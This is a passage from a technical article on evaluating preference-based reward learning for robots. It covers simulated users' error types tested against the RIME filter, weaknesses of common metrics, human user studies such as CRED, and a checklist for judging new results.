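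- Large differences in movement: the user is more likely to be wrong when the robot's joints apply much more torque in one clip than in the other.
- Near-ties: the user gives the wrong answer on the pairs for which the learner's own reward model predicts the smallest gaps.
- Hybrids: a weighted score combines near-ties with one of the other types.

They tested *RIME* (2024), a method that tries to filter out wrong answers, on these mistakes. *RIME* gives an answer a higher suspicion score when the reward model gave it a lower probability. If the model gives clip A a 95% chance of being preferred, the answer "B" gets a score of −ln 0.05 = 3.0, and the answer "A" gets 0.05. At even odds, both answers get 0.69, so the filter can't recognise a mistake.

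The table shows the average final return with *RIME* on three walking and running tasks. "Uniform" means every answer was equally likely to be wrong, and "Hybrid" combines similar clips with near-ties.

| Task | Wrong answers | Uniform | Similar clips | Near-ties | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 10% | 848 | 777 | 918 | 762 |
| | 40% | 120 | 360 | 113 | 170 |
| HalfCheetah | 10% | 652 | 585 | 550 | 562 |
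| | 40% | 309 | 270 | 2 | 0 |
| Quadruped | 10% | 575 | 443 | 460 | 326 |
| | 40% | 102 | 89 | 120 | 91 |

Li and colleagues report that with 10% wrong answers, their types of mistake did more harm than uniform ones in 20 of 24 comparisons (83%). These comparisons include a further type of mistake designed to fool *RIME*'s filter. However, each figure is an average over only five runs, and none of the 20 differences reaches twice its standard error. The collapse on HalfCheetah with 40% wrong answers is much clearer evidence.

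They also compared *RIME* with three methods that have no filter, including PEBBLE. *RIME* was not consistently the best in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah result is evidence against the filter.

These simulated users also make more mistakes than a confused person would. Someone who can't see a difference will guess and be right half the time, but the near-tie rule makes every selected answer wrong. The rule also selects pairs that the reward model can't clearly separate, which a person may find easy. It is a useful stress test, but Li and colleagues leave the question of how often real people make such mistakes to future work.

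Their tests with vision-language models, which judged images of the tasks, produced mistakes closer to natural ones. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, the smallest model gave wrong answers 46% of the time. The agent still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of answers was wrong at random. Most of the model's mistakes were about similar images, so they barely distorted the reward. On a harder task, in which a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal, the models were wrong 30% to 46% of the time and no agent learned the task.

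### When the user and the learner share a model

The main weakness of simulated users is that they often answer according to the same model the learner assumes, including the same features and β, as in the tests of information gain. Such a test can show whether the learner works when its assumptions are true, but not whether they are true.

In the first example, the cautious driver prefers the wide pass and the hurried driver prefers the tight pass, each by a reward gap of 0.4. Suppose the learner assumes β = 5 and asks a cautious person the same question ten times. If the person's β is also 5, they pick the wide pass 88% of the time, and the tight pass gets a majority in fewer than one session in 1,000. If their β is actually 1, they pick the wide pass only 60% of the time, and the tight pass gets a majority in about one session in six. In all of those sessions, the learner assigns a probability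 of at least 98% to the person being hurried. A test in which the simulated user's β matches the learner's would not reveal this problem.

A better test generates the answers with a different model from the one the learner assumes. The researcher can change β, add mistakes at a constant rate, make the simulated user's preferences depend on a feature that isn't on the learner's list, or raise the error rate over the session to imitate fatigue. If a method does better than others only when the two models match, its advantage may not hold with real people.

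### What the measures hide

Suppose the true weights are (0.95, 0.31) and the estimate is (1, 0). Their alignment is 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. For two trajectories with a feature difference of (0.1, −1), the true reward gap is 0.095 − 0.31 = −0.215, so the person prefers the second trajectory. The estimated gap is +0.1, so the learner picks the first. The learner makes this mistake whenever the second feature decides the outcome, because the estimate ignores that feature.

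If feature differences are equally likely to point in any direction, the share of pairs that the estimate ranks wrongly is the angle between the estimated and true weight vectors divided by 180°.

| Alignment | Angle | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60° | 33% |
| 0.80 | 37° | 20% |
| 0.90 | 26° | 14% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 10% |
| 0.99 | 8° | 5% |

Papers also compute alignment in two ways. *Asking Easy Questions* measures the alignment of each sampled weight vector and averages the results, while Bıyık and Sadigh average the vectors first and measure the alignment once. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0) and the belief is split evenly between (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). The first method gives 0.5, while the second gives a perfect 1 because the errors cancel, even though the belief is evenly split on whether the person likes or dislikes the second feature.

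Reward correlation avoids some of the problems with units, but it depends on which trajectories the researcher includes, and a rare error barely affects it. For example, in a set of 1,000 trajectories whose rewards have a standard deviation of 1, a learner might estimate 999 rewards perfectly but give the last trajectory, a crash, a reward of +4 instead of −4. The correlation would still be 0.97, but a planner that picks the trajectory with the highest estimated reward would choose the crash.

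Testing the resulting policy would catch that error, since the crash would lower its true return. But the return also depends on how well the planner or training algorithm worked, and a policy based on badly wrong weights can still do well in familiar conditions. *B-Pref* divides the return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, which makes tasks easier to compare. This only makes sense if returns are positive, because an agent with a return of −150 would score 1.5 against a reference return of −100, despite doing worse.

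The number of questions doesn't show how long a person spends on them. Suppose a person needs ten seconds to answer each question. Twenty questions with a five-second wait before each take five minutes, while ten questions with an 80-second wait before each take 15 minutes, so the method that asks half as many questions takes three times as long. Computing time alone is an equally incomplete measure, because random questions take almost no time to choose but their answers may give the learner very little information.

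Counting wrong answers shows how easy the questions are, but easy questions may teach the learner little. For example, nobody would wrongly prefer a pile-up to a safe drive, but the learner could have predicted that preference without asking. It also matters which questions a person gets wrong, as the CartPole result shows. With real people, researchers usually can't count wrong answers because nobody knows the right ones.

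### Four studies with people

| Study | Tasks and participants | Questions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadigh and colleagues, 2017 | Driving simulator | 10 per person | People's learned weights were similar |
| Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018 | Driver and Tosser, 10 people | 150 per task | Sensible driving after 70 questions, reasonable throws after 100 |
| *Asking Easy Questions*, 2019 | Driver and Tosser, 15 people; Fetch robot, 12 people | 30 per task, 15 from each method | Information gain asked easier questions than volume removal |
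| *CRED*, 2026 | Robot arm and street navigation, 25 people | 6 per task | Median reward correlations of 0.97 and 0.78 |

Bıyık and Sadigh wanted to show that their batch method could learn from people at all. Their study had no baseline, ease ratings or significance tests, so it can't show that the method learned faster than another would have. But it did reveal, as the simulations couldn't, that some people were unsure how to compare throws that landed between the two baskets, and that the learner stayed less certain about those people's preferences even after 150 answers.

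Participants in the 2019 study answered questions from both methods in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. After each question, they rated how easy it was to choose, on a seven-point scale, and said whether they could tell the options apart. They found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that people couldn't tell apart. Information gain mostly avoided this, and the difference was significant on Driver (p < 0.05) and Tosser (p < 0.005).

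At the end, participants compared two trajectories, each optimised for the reward that one of the methods had learned. They significantly preferred the information gain trajectory on both Driver and Tosser (p < 0.05). This is the most convincing part of the study because it tests the final behaviour against what people wanted. The comparison did not include Fetch because its trajectories take too long to optimise.

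The p-value for ease calls for some caution because the same people rated both methods, but the researchers used a two-sample test, which treats the two sets of ratings as unrelated. If they also counted each person's 15 ratings per method as independent, the p-value is too small. Simulations can have the same problem. Bıyık and Sadigh tested for significance using nine measurements from each run, or 90 measurements from only ten independent runs.

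*CRED*'s study compared the full method with two baselines from the simulations: random trajectories in random environments, and the policy for the average weights. The table gives the medians. Workload is the score on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about mental effort, and lower scores are better.

| Measure | CRED | Random trajectories | Average weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correlation, robot arm | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
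| Reward correlation, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Workload | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, all of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except its lead over random trajectories on the robot-arm task. This exception is surprising, given medians of 0.97 for CRED and 0.75 for random trajectories. Tung and colleagues mention a few outliers under both methods and suspect that some participants didn't follow the instructions.

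People found the average-weights questions slightly easier than the random ones, but the learner learned less from them, so making questions easy is not enough. The navigation result also shows that tests with simulated users can miss differences that appear with people. Random trajectories did about as well as CRED in simulation but clearly worse with people. This may be partly due to the smaller number of questions and partly because people find it hard to judge trajectories that wander aimlessly.

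### Told and private preferences

*CRED* gave its participants preferences to follow instead of asking for their own. The researchers told them to keep the robot arm away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, and mentioned that crossing grass might use more energy. The researchers could then compare the learned weights with a known answer, which is impossible when people's preferences are private.

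The researchers still had to choose exact weights. For navigation, they set the penalty per unit of distance at 6 on asphalt, 3 on grass and 1.1 on concrete. Someone with these weights would accept a concrete detour up to 5.5 times as long to avoid asphalt, and 2.7 times as long to avoid grass. The instructions didn't specify either figure, so a participant could follow them faithfully and still disagree with the "true" weights. This probably explains only a small part of the errors, because even a participant who ignored grass completely would have an alignment of 0.93 with the researchers' weights, well above the median correlation of 0.78.

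Participants also find it easier to apply an assigned preference than their own. A participant told to "avoid asphalt" can check each route against that rule, but someone choosing for themselves may not know what they want until they have seen several routes, or may change their mind halfway through. The 2019 study let people use their own preferences, but ranking the features beforehand probably made them think in terms of the learner's features.

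A researcher who doesn't know the true weights behind a person's preferences can still hold back some answers and measure how well the learned reward predicts them. Another test is to ask people to compare the final behaviours without telling them which method produced each one. A "neither" option would show when both behaviours are bad. Repeating a few questions also helps, because it shows how consistent the person is. If a person gives their preferred answer 90% of the time, their answers to a repeated question will agree about 82% of the time, provided they don't remember the first one. No learner could predict more than 90% of this person's answers, so a score of 85% would be close to the limit.

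All the samples were small. If eight out of ten people prefer a new method, the result could easily be chance (p = 0.11). With 25 people, 18 would have to prefer it to reach p < 0.05. *CRED* recruited 25 people aged 20 to 39 on a university campus, 18 of them men. They may be more comfortable with robots and diagrams than many people who would use a delivery or household robot. They also judged arrows drawn over a picture of the scene, so the ease ratings may not carry over to videos or watching a real robot.

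### Judging a new result

- Look for random questions among the baselines, as well as the best earlier method. If the new method changes both the trajectories and the way it scores questions, there should be a test of each change alone.
- Compare the methods at the number of questions a person would really answer. A lead after 100 questions is of little use if people stop after ten.
- Check that every method had the same computing budget, including any simulator runs before the first question. The waiting time per question should be in the paper too.
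- Find out how often the simulated users were wrong and whether they followed the learner's own choice model. Results should hold up with different kinds of mistakes, not just with a different amount of the same kind.
- See whether the learned reward was tested on new maps, traffic or starting positions. *B-Pref* lists changes like these among the things it doesn't cover, so a high score there says nothing about them.
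- Ask what the people in the study did. They may have followed instructions or their own preferences, and judged the questions or the robot's final behaviour. A method meant for personal use needs evidence from people who chose for themselves and then preferred the result.
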